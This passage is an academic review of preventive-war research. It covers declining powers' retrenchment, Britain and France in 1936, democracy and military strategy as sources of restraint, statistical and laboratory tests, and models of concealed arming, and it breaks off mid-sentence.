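*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent's policy summary for the Belfer Center, compares declining great powers with the others over five-year periods. On average, great powers that were not declining increased their military spending by 8.4% and their personnel by 2.1%, while declining powers increased their spending by only 2.2% and reduced their personnel by 0.8%. Declining powers were also 26% less likely to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average great power.

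The states that declined fastest retrenched most. One might have expected them to attack most often, because in Powell's model a faster shift in power makes war more likely.

Retrenchment may also have helped. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched later recovered their rank, and none of the other three did. But if the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the eighteen cases, all six would have gone to retrenching states about 27% of the time. The rate of war is uncertain too, because even if the eighteen cases were a random sample, four wars would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 48%.

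The rule for selecting cases may also exclude some successful preventive wars. A state enters the data only after losing its rank, and a state that won a preventive war might never have lost it.

In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), a review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, Zelikow objects to measuring decline by national output alone. That measure leaves out Germany's fear of decline before 1914, probably the most important case for the theory. It also shows no decline in China since 1950, despite the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Zelikow would have preferred a list of the times when a country seriously debated its own decline, and he thinks such a list would still support the book's main argument. But his Chinese examples are mixed. China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India in the years around the famine, whereas after the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution it sought better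 relations with the United States. Of the book's sixteen cases, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), two states kept to their existing policies, one expanded and the rest retrenched.

A successful recovery can alarm other states. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy. This retrenchment worked, but Russia's recovery gave Germany a reason to fight. The military programme that Russia began in 1912 greatly alarmed German generals.

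### What the stronger state does next

A declining state has less reason to fight if it expects its rival to treat it well later. Shifrinson (2020), in *Partnership or Predation?*, argues that rising states often support declining powers. Their choice depends on whether the declining power could be useful against other challengers and on its military strength, because a well-armed state is dangerous to prey on. A reviewer in War on the Rocks takes this to mean that a rising state should weaken a declining rival only if that is safe and it does not need the rival's help against anyone else.

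Shifrinson's two main cases are Britain after 1945 and the Soviet Union in the later 1980s. Britain was declining relative to both the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which could use its help against the other. The Soviet Union of the later 1980s still had a huge army but could offer the United States much less help against a third power.

If Shifrinson is right, the fear behind preventive war is sometimes exaggerated, since a rising state will not always use its advantage to the full. But the declining state is protected only while the rising state needs its help, and the rising state cannot guarantee that it always will. His argument also complicates the case for retrenchment, because a declining state that cuts its army to revive its economy becomes less dangerous to attack.

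### Britain and France in 1936

The best-known argument against restraint comes from the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles gave France a buffer against invasion by barring Germany from keeping troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. In March 1936 Hitler sent a fairly small force into the zone, and neither France nor Britain drove it out. Some historians and policymakers, including Henry Kissinger, regard this as a missed chance to stop him, according to RealClearHistory's *Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (2026).

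France came close to acting. Its foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures", according to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland*. Scott Silverstone of the US Military Academy says in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019) that the French government was willing to push the Germans back across the Rhine, but only with at least political support from Britain, which Britain refused. France may therefore have had a strong preventive motive and still held back because of an ally.

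Scholars disagree about why Britain refused. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed that Germany was already ahead by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade. A government that expects such a reversal should wait, because its chances of winning will improve. Levy considers the belief that the shift was temporary the critical reason for British policy.

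Silverstone emphasises British leaders' doubt about Hitler. In 1936 they did not know that he would start a world war whatever they did, and they feared that attacking him would guarantee one. They also worried that even a successful attack would leave an unstable peace that few people considered legitimate. These explanations conflict to some extent, because a government convinced that war is coming anyway has little reason to worry about causing one. British leaders may have differed among themselves, or each may have thought war likely but not certain.

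*When states appease* offers a domestic explanation. Neville Chamberlain faced strong party and electoral pressure to spend money at home, and concessions to Germany were a cheaper way to limit the danger. This explains British policy after he became prime minister in 1937 better than it explains the decision of 1936, when Stanley Baldwin was in office.

If Britain and France had fought Germany over the Rhineland in 1936, the war would probably have been shorter and less destructive than the one that began in 1939, because Germany had reintroduced conscription only a year earlier. It is harder to say whether they should have known this. Suppose that a war in 1936 would have done 1 unit of damage and settled the matter for good, while a later war would have done 5. Attacking would then have done less damage on average than waiting if waiting carried more than a 20% chance of a later war. If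 instead there was a 30% chance that a defeated Germany would recover and fight again, attacking would have done 2.5 units of damage on average, and the chance of a later war if they waited would have had to exceed 50%.

Silverstone thinks the risk of a second war is usually high. From cases spanning 2,500 years, he concluded that most preventive attacks created a greater danger because they deepened the rivalry and left the victim wanting revenge. He found only two exceptions, Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's strike on a Syrian nuclear site in 2007. But his evidence cannot separate the effects of an attack from those of the hostility that led to it. States usually attack the rivals they fear most, and many of those rivalries would have stayed dangerous anyway. The argument about revenge is also weaker for Hitler, who already wanted to overturn the settlement of 1919.

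The forecast that Ripsman and Levy describe proved partly right. By 1940 Britain had the radar stations and modern fighters it had lacked in 1936, and they helped it survive. But Germany had also armed quickly, and had taken over Austria and the Czech arms industry. It defeated France in six weeks. Waiting therefore looks like a clear mistake for France, but it is less certain whether Britain lost more than it gained.

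A declining state that buys time to recover should expect its rival to notice, which can give the rival its own motive for preventive war. If British leaders were right that the balance would turn in their favour by about 1940, Germany had a reason to fight before then.

### Whether democracy explains restraint

Britain and France were both democracies, and Randall Schweller thought democracy explained why such states wait. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, he claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, while declining authoritarian leaders preferred to fight one. Democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the rising state was also a democracy. He expected public opinion and democratic institutions to prevent attacks on strong opponents, but not necessarily on weak ones.

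Elected leaders do have particular reasons to delay. They take the blame for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, and Levy cites strong evidence that they are more likely than authoritarian leaders to lose office after a defeat. Schweller quotes Baldwin's defence of his caution over rearmament in 1935, in which he told the House of Commons that nothing would have made an election defeat more certain than asking the country to rearm. Voters would hardly have supported an attack if they were unwilling to pay for weapons.

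But democracies have acted on a preventive motive, and Levy calls Schweller's claim too strong. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt bought Czech arms, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely on the grounds that Iraq might acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq was much weaker than the United States, so the 2003 invasion does not contradict the narrower claim about strong opponents. Israel's attack on Egypt is a better counterexample, unless the claim covers only great powers.

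Public attitudes can also change. Silverstone says that American leaders could openly argue for preventive war only from the 1990s, and that presidents led the public toward the idea. In his account, Defence Secretary William Perry urged strikes on North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994, but President Clinton rejected them.

Non-democracies have also shown restraint. Schweller himself notes that France, then ruled by Napoleon III, stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria in 1866, although the winner stood to unite much of Germany. MacDonald and Parent found that declining democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to retrench.

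### Whether a quick victory seems possible

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, thinks military plans matter more than the form of government. He distinguishes attrition, in which an army wears the enemy down in a series of frontal battles, from manoeuvre, in which it gets behind the enemy and cuts its communications, so that the enemy collapses before most of its forces have fought. The standard example of a manoeuvre strategy is Germany's pre-1914 Schlieffen Plan.

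Lee expects a manoeuvre strategy to make a declining state more willing to fight for three reasons. First, the state expects to win quickly and with few losses. Second, it will lose this chance as its rival grows and gains enough troops to fill the gaps in its own defences. Third, the strategy depends on surprise, so the declining state cannot reveal how strong it is, and the rising state underestimates it and offers too little. A state with an attrition strategy expects a long war whenever it fights, and others can judge its strength more easily.

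Lee tested this on twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. In each pair, relative national output had changed by at least 20% over roughly a decade, and the declining state's planners regarded the other state as their main enemy in the region. The table follows his classification of strategies and attackers, but he did not classify governments. The democracy column counts Britain as a democracy throughout and France from 1870.

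| Declining state | Rising state and period | Strategy | Democracy | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany, 1860–70 | Manoeuvre | No | Declining state |
| Japan | Russia, 1880–1904 | Manoeuvre | No | Declining state |
| Germany | Russia, 1890–1914 | Manoeuvre | No | Declining state |
| Germany | Soviet Union, 1925–41 | Manoeuvre | No | Declining state |
| Japan | United States, 1933–41 | Manoeuvre | No | Declining state |
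| Austria-Hungary | Russia, 1890–1914 | Attrition | No | Declining state |
| Russia | Germany, 1870–90 | Attrition | No | Nobody |
| Britain | United States, 1860–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Nobody |
| France | Germany, 1880–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |
| Britain | Germany, 1890–1914 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |
| France | Germany, 1929–39 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |
| Britain | Germany, 1925–39 | Attrition | Yes | Rising state |

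All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked. Lee also predicted peace whenever the declining state had an attrition strategy, but five of those seven pairs went to war. In four of the five, however, the rising state attacked. Lee's rule is therefore right about whether the declining state would strike first in eleven of the twelve cases. Copeland's rule, that declining states attack when they have marked military superiority, is right in eight.

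Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 with an attrition strategy, so lacking a quick way to win does not always restrain a declining state. Germany had the Schlieffen Plan for years before it went to war, so having a manoeuvre strategy does not explain when a state attacks.

Lee's evidence fits Schweller's argument about democracy just as well. All five democracies in the table held back and six of the seven other states attacked, so his argument is also right in eleven of the twelve cases. The two rules disagree only about Austria-Hungary, which supports Schweller, and Russia between 1870 and 1890, which supports Lee. Every democracy in the table had an attrition strategy, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether democracy or strategy restrained them. Democracy may even have led to the attrition strategies, if voters were unwilling to pay for an army built to attack.

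The direction of causation is also uncertain. For wars that the declining state started, Lee classified only the plan in force when fighting began. A government that has decided to fight will tell its generals to find a way to win quickly, so its plan results from the decision. Lee replies that states cannot have such a plan merely because they want one, and cites Austria-Hungary. The reply is fair, but it depends on that single case.

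War followed in ten of Lee's twelve cases, compared with at most four of MacDonald and Parent's eighteen. Lee counted only pairs in which the declining state already saw the other as its main enemy, whereas MacDonald and Parent counted any lasting loss of rank and covered a period that extends into the nuclear age. The ten cases of war in Lee's study also involve only four wars. The wars of 1870 and 1904 account for one case each, and the two world wars for four each. Lee's later book, *Power Shifts, Strategy and War*, extends the argument to fourteen power shifts. The earlier article had excluded two Cold War shifts because of nuclear weapons, the American decline relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961 and the Soviet decline from 1970 to 1985. Neither led to war between the two countries.

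### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not avoid war by reducing the shift in power. In his model, two states that know everything relevant never fight over a shift in power if they can negotiate over what makes them powerful.

The two-period example of the threshold for war shows how this could work. The declining state's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and war was worth 1.5 to it, while the best available peace was worth only 1.4. If the rising state scraps part of an arms programme, so that the declining state's chance falls only to 0.45, the best peace is worth 1.55 to the declining state and a bargain becomes possible. The rising state also benefits, because it can give its rival 1.5 and keep 0.5, whereas it could expect only 0.3 from war today.

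Chadefaux concludes that when a shift in power does lead to war, negotiating over power must have been impossible or its drawbacks too great. He gives three possible reasons. Third parties can get in the way, for example because a state may need the weapons it would give up to reassure one neighbour for defence against another. Domestic politics may prevent a government from disarming. States also cannot always exchange one kind of power for another (the problem of fungibility).

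Another difficulty is that a bargain over power removes the commitment problem only if breaking it takes long enough for the other side to respond. A demilitarised zone is one of Chadefaux's examples of such a bargain, but Hitler ended the one in the Rhineland in a day, even though Germany had accepted it voluntarily in the Locarno treaties of 1925. A limit on battleships comes closer to meeting the condition, because a navy needs years to replace them.

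### Uncertain forecasts

A government may also wait because it is not sure it will decline. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub drop the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In their model, states estimate the shift from past and present strength and revise the estimate as they learn more. Commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than earlier models predict. A sudden advantage is also less dangerous, since neither side can be sure it will last. Bas and Schub report that data on wars between states support the model.

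In the same two-period example, suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.8. The best peace is then worth 1.65 to it, more than the 1.5 it expects from war. It should attack only if it is more than 80% sure of the decline.

This result depends on what the declining state thinks might happen instead of the decline it fears. In the example, uncertainty makes peace more attractive because the state might not decline at all. If it thought its chance would fall to either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability, its best peace would be worth the same as if it were certain of 0.3, and it would attack. Leaders may also be too pessimistic, as Germany's were about Russia's growth before 1914. Uncertainty restrained Britain in 1936 because its leaders thought they might catch up.

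### Containment as a test of intentions

A declining state may be unsure of both the rising state's aims and its future strength. It can learn little from friendly behaviour, because a hostile rising state has good reason to act friendly until it is stronger. Some scholars conclude that preventive war is often unavoidable even between states whose aims are compatible.

In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) argues that a declining state can avoid preventive war by hedging, or containing the rising state in limited ways that stop short of war. It might strengthen an alliance or restrict some exports while continuing to cooperate elsewhere. Hedging reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so if the rising state still cooperates, that is better evidence that it means well. In Yoder's model, this evidence is strong enough to avert preventive war even when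 the shift in power is large.

Suppose a declining state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hostile. A friendly rival would always cooperate, and a hostile one would cooperate 90% of the time to appear friendly. If the rival cooperates, the declining state should still put the chance of hostility at 47%. If hedging means that a hostile rival would cooperate only 20% of the time, the same cooperation lowers that chance to 17%.

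The argument applies only while the rising state's aims are in doubt. Yoder accepts that a declining state may rationally fight a rival whose goals it knows are incompatible with its own, the situation Fearon and Powell analyse. Containment can also make war more likely, as when American trade restrictions gave Japan a stronger reason to attack in 1941.

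## Statistical and laboratory tests

Scholars disagree widely about how common preventive war is. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and Schroeder regarded preventive war as an ordinary tool of statecraft. Dan Reiter, who counted only pre-emptive wars, found three since 1815: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Lindley counted preventive and pre-emptive wars together and found that they made up 29% of wars.

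### Why the counts disagree

Subtracting Reiter's three wars from Lindley's 23 does not give a count of preventive wars, because the two lists do not match. Of Reiter's three, only the Six-Day War belongs to the group that Lindley considers clearest, in which a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one. In Lindley's data, Austria-Hungary is both the revisionist and the initiator in 1914, so under his rule the First World War is neither pre-emptive nor preventive. The Korean War is among his uncertain cases because of North Korea's attack on the South, not China's intervention. The Second World War appears as a single war that Germany began in 1939, so Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's on the United States are not classified separately.

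Taylor also wrote about far fewer wars. Lindley's list includes five between European great powers in Taylor's period: the Crimean War and the wars of 1859, 1866, 1870 and 1914. Three of the five are in Lindley's clearest group, compared with 12 of the other 74 wars (16%). The Crimean War qualifies only because the Ottoman Empire attacked Russia before Britain and France joined, so the match with Taylor's view is partly accidental. Still, the choice of wars explains some of the gap between "every war" and 29%.

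Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how scholars define preventive war. Schroeder includes wars fought to rescue a failing international order, but Levy's narrower definition requires more than that aim. Taylor's claim is easiest to defend if any serious fear of a rival's gains makes a war preventive, and much harder under the strict standard Vasquez applied to 1914.

Lindley reports that his two kinds of war have become more common. The clearest cases rose from 15% of wars between 1816 and 1900 (5 of 32) to 30% between 1946 and 1997 (7 of 23). But with so few wars, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a fifth of the time. Lindley also warns against making too much of the trend.

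Lebow tried to identify motives directly. He used documents and historians' accounts to judge why the initiators fought in 94 wars since 1648, each involving at least one dominant, great or rising power. Of the 107 motives he recorded, 19 (18%) were security and 62 (58%) were standing. The rest were revenge, material interest and a mixed category. Some wars had more than one motive, so security contributed to roughly a fifth of the 94 wars.

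Preventive wars must be fewer than that, because Lebow's security category also includes pre-emption and any war fought to preserve a state's territory, independence or regime, such as the coalition wars against revolutionary France. He defined security broadly to be fair to theories he doubted. He also coded only the motives of initiators, and concedes that this makes security look less important than it was, because the states they attacked were often fighting for survival. That omission matters less here, since a state that is only defending itself is not waging a preventive war. It would matter if a declining state had manoeuvred its rival into attacking, but Lebow allowed for at least one such trick by treating Prussia as the real initiator in 1870, although France declared war.

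Lebow's "roughly a fifth" is close to the bottom of Lindley's range, but the two figures are based on different wars. Lebow gives security and standing equal weight in explaining why Germany and Austria-Hungary fought in 1914, and he attributes the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 to security. Lindley's rule excludes both wars, so the similar totals are weak evidence that either method has found the right cases.

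Lebow also reports that no dominant power began a war against a rising one, which, if true, would be a serious problem for the idea that leading states strike at their challengers. But this result depends heavily on how he classifies states. He relied on contemporaries' opinions to decide which states were dominant, and after 1658 only France (until 1815) and the United States (since the First World War) qualify. He classes Germany from 1871 as a great power but never as a dominant one, and Russia in 1914 as a long-established great power. Copeland's two main cases, the German attacks on Russia in 1914 and on the Soviet Union in 1941, therefore could not have contradicted Lebow's claim. Lebow also puts the 1941 invasion in the mixed category because he thinks it defies rational explanation.

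Lebow's figures do allow a rough estimate of how often different kinds of state began wars.

| Kind of state | Wars begun | Years covered | Wars begun per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 24 | 247 | 9.7 |
| Rising | 29 | 643 | 4.5 |
| Great | 49 | 1,259 | 3.9 |
| Declining | at most 18 | 498 | at most 3.6 |

The years are totals for all the states in each class. The figure for declining powers is an upper limit because Lebow's total leaves 18 initiators for declining and weak states combined, and the other numbers are approximate because his totals vary between passages. On this count, a power in recognised decline was no more likely to start a war than an ordinary great power. But Lebow's declining powers are once-great states such as Poland after 1733 and the Ottoman Empire after 1683, and most were well past the stage at which a preventive war might have saved them. Copeland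 is concerned with states that are still strong, and Lebow's categories cannot separate dominant powers that feared decline from those that only wanted more.

### Adding the pairs that stayed at peace

Classifying wars can show what share of them were preventive, but not whether fear of decline makes war more likely. Lemke complained in 2003 that nobody had tested this statistically, although many theories relied on it. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), he constructed a measure of the preventive motive, calculated how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present in both types of dyad he studied, but it had no consistent effect.

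Both findings can be true only if the preventive motive was also common among pairs of states that stayed at peace. This would explain why historians such as Taylor were so impressed by preventive motives while Lemke found that they predicted little.

Lemke's result does not show that fear of decline has no effect. An estimate can be inconsistent because the effect is small, because wars are too rare to measure it precisely, or because the measure does not capture what leaders feared. The last possibility is particularly serious in this field, since a data set may record how each state's power changed but not what anyone expected.

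*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of online course notes on conflict data, shows how such a test works. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were neighbours or included a major power. Each state's power is its share of the world total on the Correlates of War index, which combines population, industry and armed forces. The size of a shift is 1 − k, where k compares the ratio of the two states' power in one year with the ratio in the next:

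k = (A's power now × B's power next year) / (A's power next year × B's power now)

If k is above 1, the calculation uses 1/k instead, so the measure lies between 0 and 1. Suppose A has 10% of world power in both years, while B's share grows from 8% to 8.8%. The formula gives a k of 1.1, the inverse is about 0.91, and the shift is 0.09. Most pairs in the data change slowly, with an average shift of 0.08 and a median of 0.05.

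The notes then use a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate whether a shift in the coming year makes a dispute more likely to begin this year. It does, and the result is statistically significant, but the notes call the practical difference negligible. The estimate compares no shift (0 on the measure) with the complete collapse of one side relative to the other (1). A typical shift would have only about a twentieth of that effect.

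Even this small effect might have another explanation. The test uses the power each state actually had a year later, which the dispute itself can change. A government that gets into a confrontation in March may call up reserves and expand arms production by December, in which case the dispute caused the shift in power. The outcome also includes threats and displays of force, not only wars. And because the analysis does not distinguish the rising state from the declining one, it would count an attack by a confident rising state as support for the commitment problem.

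### Expected power instead of observed power

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecast as a substitute for what leaders expected. In support of the preventive war hypothesis, they found that when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it.

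This matches the bargaining models more closely than a test of only whether power shifts and whether war occurs, because it concerns attacks on the state expected to gain power.

Their result might differ from one based on observed power because a successful preventive war stops the shift that provoked it. A researcher who looks afterwards for pairs of states in which one side rose may therefore miss the pairs in which the motive was strong enough to cause a war.

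An invented example shows how far this can distort a result. Leaders in 100 out of 1,000 pairs of states expect a large shift in power. Eight of those pairs go to war, and each war prevents the shift. Of the 92 pairs that stay at peace, 80 experience the expected shift. Among the other 900 pairs, 9 go to war for unrelated reasons, and 20 of those that stay at peace experience a large shift that nobody foresaw.

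| Invented figures | Pairs | Wars | Share that go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders expected a large shift | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Leaders did not expect one | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| A large shift later took place | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| No large shift took place | 900 | 17 | 1.9% |

A shift that leaders expect makes war eight times as likely, but large shifts appear to carry no risk of war when they are measured by what happened later. Real data would be less extreme, because many preventive wars fail and some shifts continue regardless. But a weaker distortion of the same kind could still turn a positive effect into an inconsistent one like Lemke's. Using past growth instead of later growth avoids this problem but creates another, since everybody may expect a state that has grown fast for ten years to slow down.

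Leaders did not have Bell and Johnson's model, and they sometimes misjudged their rivals, as Germany misjudged Russia before 1914. The model would have to reproduce those mistakes to classify such cases correctly. A forecast built from general indicators of national strength would also be slow to reflect sudden military gains. Such errors would often hide a real effect, so a positive finding despite them is fairly encouraging for the theory.

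The finding shows the direction of the effect but is little help in judging how much danger a declining state's rival is in. War between any two states is rare in any given year. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, and the rival's expected rise doubled it. The chance of at least one attack in twenty years would then go from about 2% to about 4%, so peace would still be much more likely.

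### Whether the rising state can borrow

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model, so a rising state that cannot give its rival enough today can borrow the rest.

In the two-period example where the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the best peace was worth 0.1 less to it than war. If the rising state can borrow that 0.1 and hand it over along with the whole of today's prize, peace becomes worth as much as war to the declining state. The rising state expects to keep 0.6 in the second period, compared with 0.3 from fighting today, so it can repay up to 0.3, or three times what it borrowed. If the second period comes twenty years after the first, the bargain is possible at interest rates of up to about 5.6% a year, and the two states fight if rates are higher.

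Higher interest rates therefore discourage war by making it more expensive to pay for, but they also encourage it by making it more expensive to buy off a frightened rival. The study extends Lemke's analysis of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and reports evidence that higher interest on government debt made war more likely. The causation could also run the other way, because lenders who expect a war may demand higher interest before it starts.

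The study's other main result is that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. In the plain two-period model, a guaranteed 10-point fall in the chance of winning and a one-in-five chance of a 50-point fall are equally dangerous, because the declining state cares only about the average. In the model with debt, the small chance of a large fall is more dangerous. In Bas and Schub's model, by contrast, uncertainty about future power generally makes war less likely. The study used the historical data to test the effect of interest rates, so the claim about extreme shifts is still a theoretical result.

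### Creating a power shift in the laboratory

Researchers using statistical tests have to guess what leaders expected, but in a laboratory the experimenter can tell players exactly how their odds will change. Tingley (2011) did this in *The Dark Side of the Future*, with 72 students playing a game that followed Fearon's model.

The students played in anonymous pairs over a computer network. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth $1, and player B accepted or refused. If B refused, each lost 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the prize for that round and every later round. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70% from the second round on. B was therefore the declining side, and a refusal in the first round corresponded to a preventive war. Both players knew all of this and had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

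Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last. After each round, it continued with a probability of 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the others. The short game lasts about 1.4 rounds on average and the long game about 3.3. The shift in power was the same in both.

In the long game, B should always refuse. Refusing in the first round is worth an average of 0.7 × $3.33 − $0.20 = $2.13. Accepting is worth at most $1.56, the whole first dollar plus the 56 cents B can expect later. In the short game, refusing is worth 80 cents, and B can expect about 7 cents from later rounds after accepting, so B should accept any first offer above 73 cents. If everyone played as the theory predicts, A would make such an offer and B would accept it.

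The students went through the whole set of opponents twice. The table shows how often B refused the first offer.

| Size of first offer | Short game, first time | Long game, first time | Short game, second time | Long game, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

As the students gained experience, they refused more often when the future was longer, as the theory predicts. The difference is clear for generous offers but weak across all offers, where a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A longer future usually helps people cooperate in experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. But when power is going to shift, a longer future can make agreement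 harder, because the declining side has more to lose by waiting.

The model was much worse at predicting how often people would fight. It predicted that B would always refuse in the long game and never in the short one. The students accepted 39% of generous offers in the long game, even though accepting 80 cents left B with an expected $1.36, compared with $2.13 for refusing. In the short game, they refused about half of all first offers, partly because the offers were low. The average offer in the second run was only 63 cents, and the lottery was worth more to B than any offer below 73 cents.

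Tingley sees a learning effect, because the gap between the two games widened as the students gained experience. The evidence for this is mixed. In the long game, refusals of generous offers rose from 43% to 61%, closer to the prediction. But they also rose in the short game, from 24% to 35%, although B should have accepted most such offers there. Tingley also ran the long game with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the estimate's uncertainty ranges from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

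The experiment also has no group whose odds stayed the same. A longer game makes fighting cheaper relative to the winnings. The combined cost of 40 cents is about 28% of the total prize the pair could expect in the short game, but only 12% in the long one. A player who enjoyed gambling might have gambled more in the long game even if power had never shifted. A group with steady odds would have shown how much of the difference between the two games this explains.

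Other researchers have looked for the effect of the commitment problem more directly, in experiments. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, randomly assigned players to the conditions that create one. Kai Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, turned Fearon's explanations into crisis-bargaining games, compared people's choices with the predictions, and reports positive results. He also examined Japan's decisions before the attack on Pearl Harbor, because students in a laboratory may not behave like a cabinet. He thinks the agreement between the two kinds of evidence strengthens the causal argument. The historical evidence is still open to the usual objection that Japan is a case in which war happened.

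### Fighting to save the cost of arms

A longer future can also encourage war between players who are not declining. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied two identical sides that compete over a prize in every period. If they settle, each must keep paying for arms to protect its bargaining position. If they fight, part of that period's prize is destroyed, but the winner takes the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms.

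Suppose the prize is worth 100 each period and arms cost each side 10. Settling gives each side 50 − 10 = 40 per period. A fight destroys a fifth of the current prize and gives each side an even chance of winning. If the game has a 50% chance of continuing after each period, settling every period is worth 80 to each side. Fighting is also worth 80: 30 in the first period and an average of 50 afterwards. Fighting is worth more than settling if the chance of continuing is above 50%.

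In the experiment, subjects chose between a certain payment from settling and the gamble of a conflict. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a version that lasted only one period. The result agrees with Tingley's but has a different cause. Power in this game shifts only as a result of a fight, so neither side starts with a reason to fear decline. The game is closer to Eisenhower's worry about paying to deter the Soviet Union forever, and its result is not evidence that declining states attack.

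The result also depends on how much a fight destroys. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the damage is the same however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on their experiment, argues that it is more reasonable to assume that damage grows with the amount of arms, and that cooperation then becomes more likely. This matters for great powers because the weapons that are expensive to maintain are often the ones that would do the most harm.

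### What the laboratory can and cannot measure

The main advantage of these games is that researchers know the players' situation. German leaders had several motives in 1914, and nobody can test what they would have done if Russia had been weaker. Tingley's game has no allies, voters or old grievances. Both players know the odds, and chance decides which of them will be the declining side. If people refuse generous offers more often in one version of the game than in another, misjudged strength or a hostile ideology cannot be the reason.

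But the rates of conflict cannot be applied to states. The subjects risked 20 cents, and no lives were at stake. Refusing an offer meant playing a lottery, which some people may enjoy, and the instructions did not describe it as a war. One person decided for each side, with no equivalent of a general or foreign minister who could object. The subjects were also students, though Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way.

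The experiment differs most from real cases in the size of the power shift. Tingley changed the odds of winning from 30% to 70% between two rounds to make the commitment problem noticeable. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined power, that is a shift of 0.82 on the scale used in *Commitment Problems*. The median shift in a year on that scale is 0.05. An ordinary pair of states would need about 33 years of median shifts, all in the same direction, to change as much as the students' odds did.

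## When arming can be hidden

In Tingley's game, the odds changed on a set schedule, regardless of how the students played. Governments usually have more control over their strength, because they decide whether to enlarge an army or build a nuclear weapon, and may be able to hide the decision. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid power shifts are endogenous, meaning that states cause them by choosing to arm.

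A government can double its military budget in a year, while populations and economies rarely change that fast. Slow growth can still produce a larger shift in power eventually, and Krainin showed that such gradual shifts can lead to war. But if Debs and Monteiro are right, the sudden shifts that are most dangerous in Powell's model mostly happen because governments choose to make them.

Fearon and Powell take the power shift as given, so in their models a large enough shift makes war unavoidable. If a state can choose whether to arm, it may never begin a large shift that its rival could see coming, because the rival could attack before the weapons were ready.

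### A target that may be arming

In Debs and Monteiro's simplest game, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One state, the target, decides at the start whether to arm at a cost k. New weapons take time to build, so they would strengthen the target only in the second period. If the target arms, its rival sees proof with probability p. If the target does not arm, the rival never sees proof. A rival that sees no proof therefore cannot be sure whether the target has not armed or has hidden its work. The rival then either attacks, which stops the weapons from being built, or proposes a division of the prize.

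The outcome depends on how k compares with two other quantities. E is the target's gain from arming, and C is the cost of a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro define them as

E = δ[wT(1) − wT(0)]

C = 1 − wT(0) − wD(0)

where wT(0) and wT(1) are what the target could expect from a war without and with the new weapons, wD(0) is what the rival could expect from a war now, and δ is the value of the second period relative to the first. Whatever the target gains by arming, the rival loses. The rival also bears all of C, because in peacetime it can offer the target only as much as the target would get by fighting, and keep the rest.

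If E is smaller than k, arming is not worth the price. If E is larger than k but smaller than C, the target arms and power shifts without a war, because the rival would lose more by attacking than by accepting the shift.

War is possible only if E is larger than both k and C. In that case, the rival will attack if it sees proof that the target is arming. If the rival is certain to see that proof, a target that arms will pay k and get a war instead of its weapons, so it does not arm and the rival has no reason to attack. This is true however large the potential shift in power, and a larger shift even makes the rival's threat more believable.

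Detection does not have to be perfect. If the rival attacks only when it has proof, a target that arms will escape notice with probability 1 − p, so its average gain is (1 − p)E. It will not arm if this is no more than k. Peace is therefore certain when

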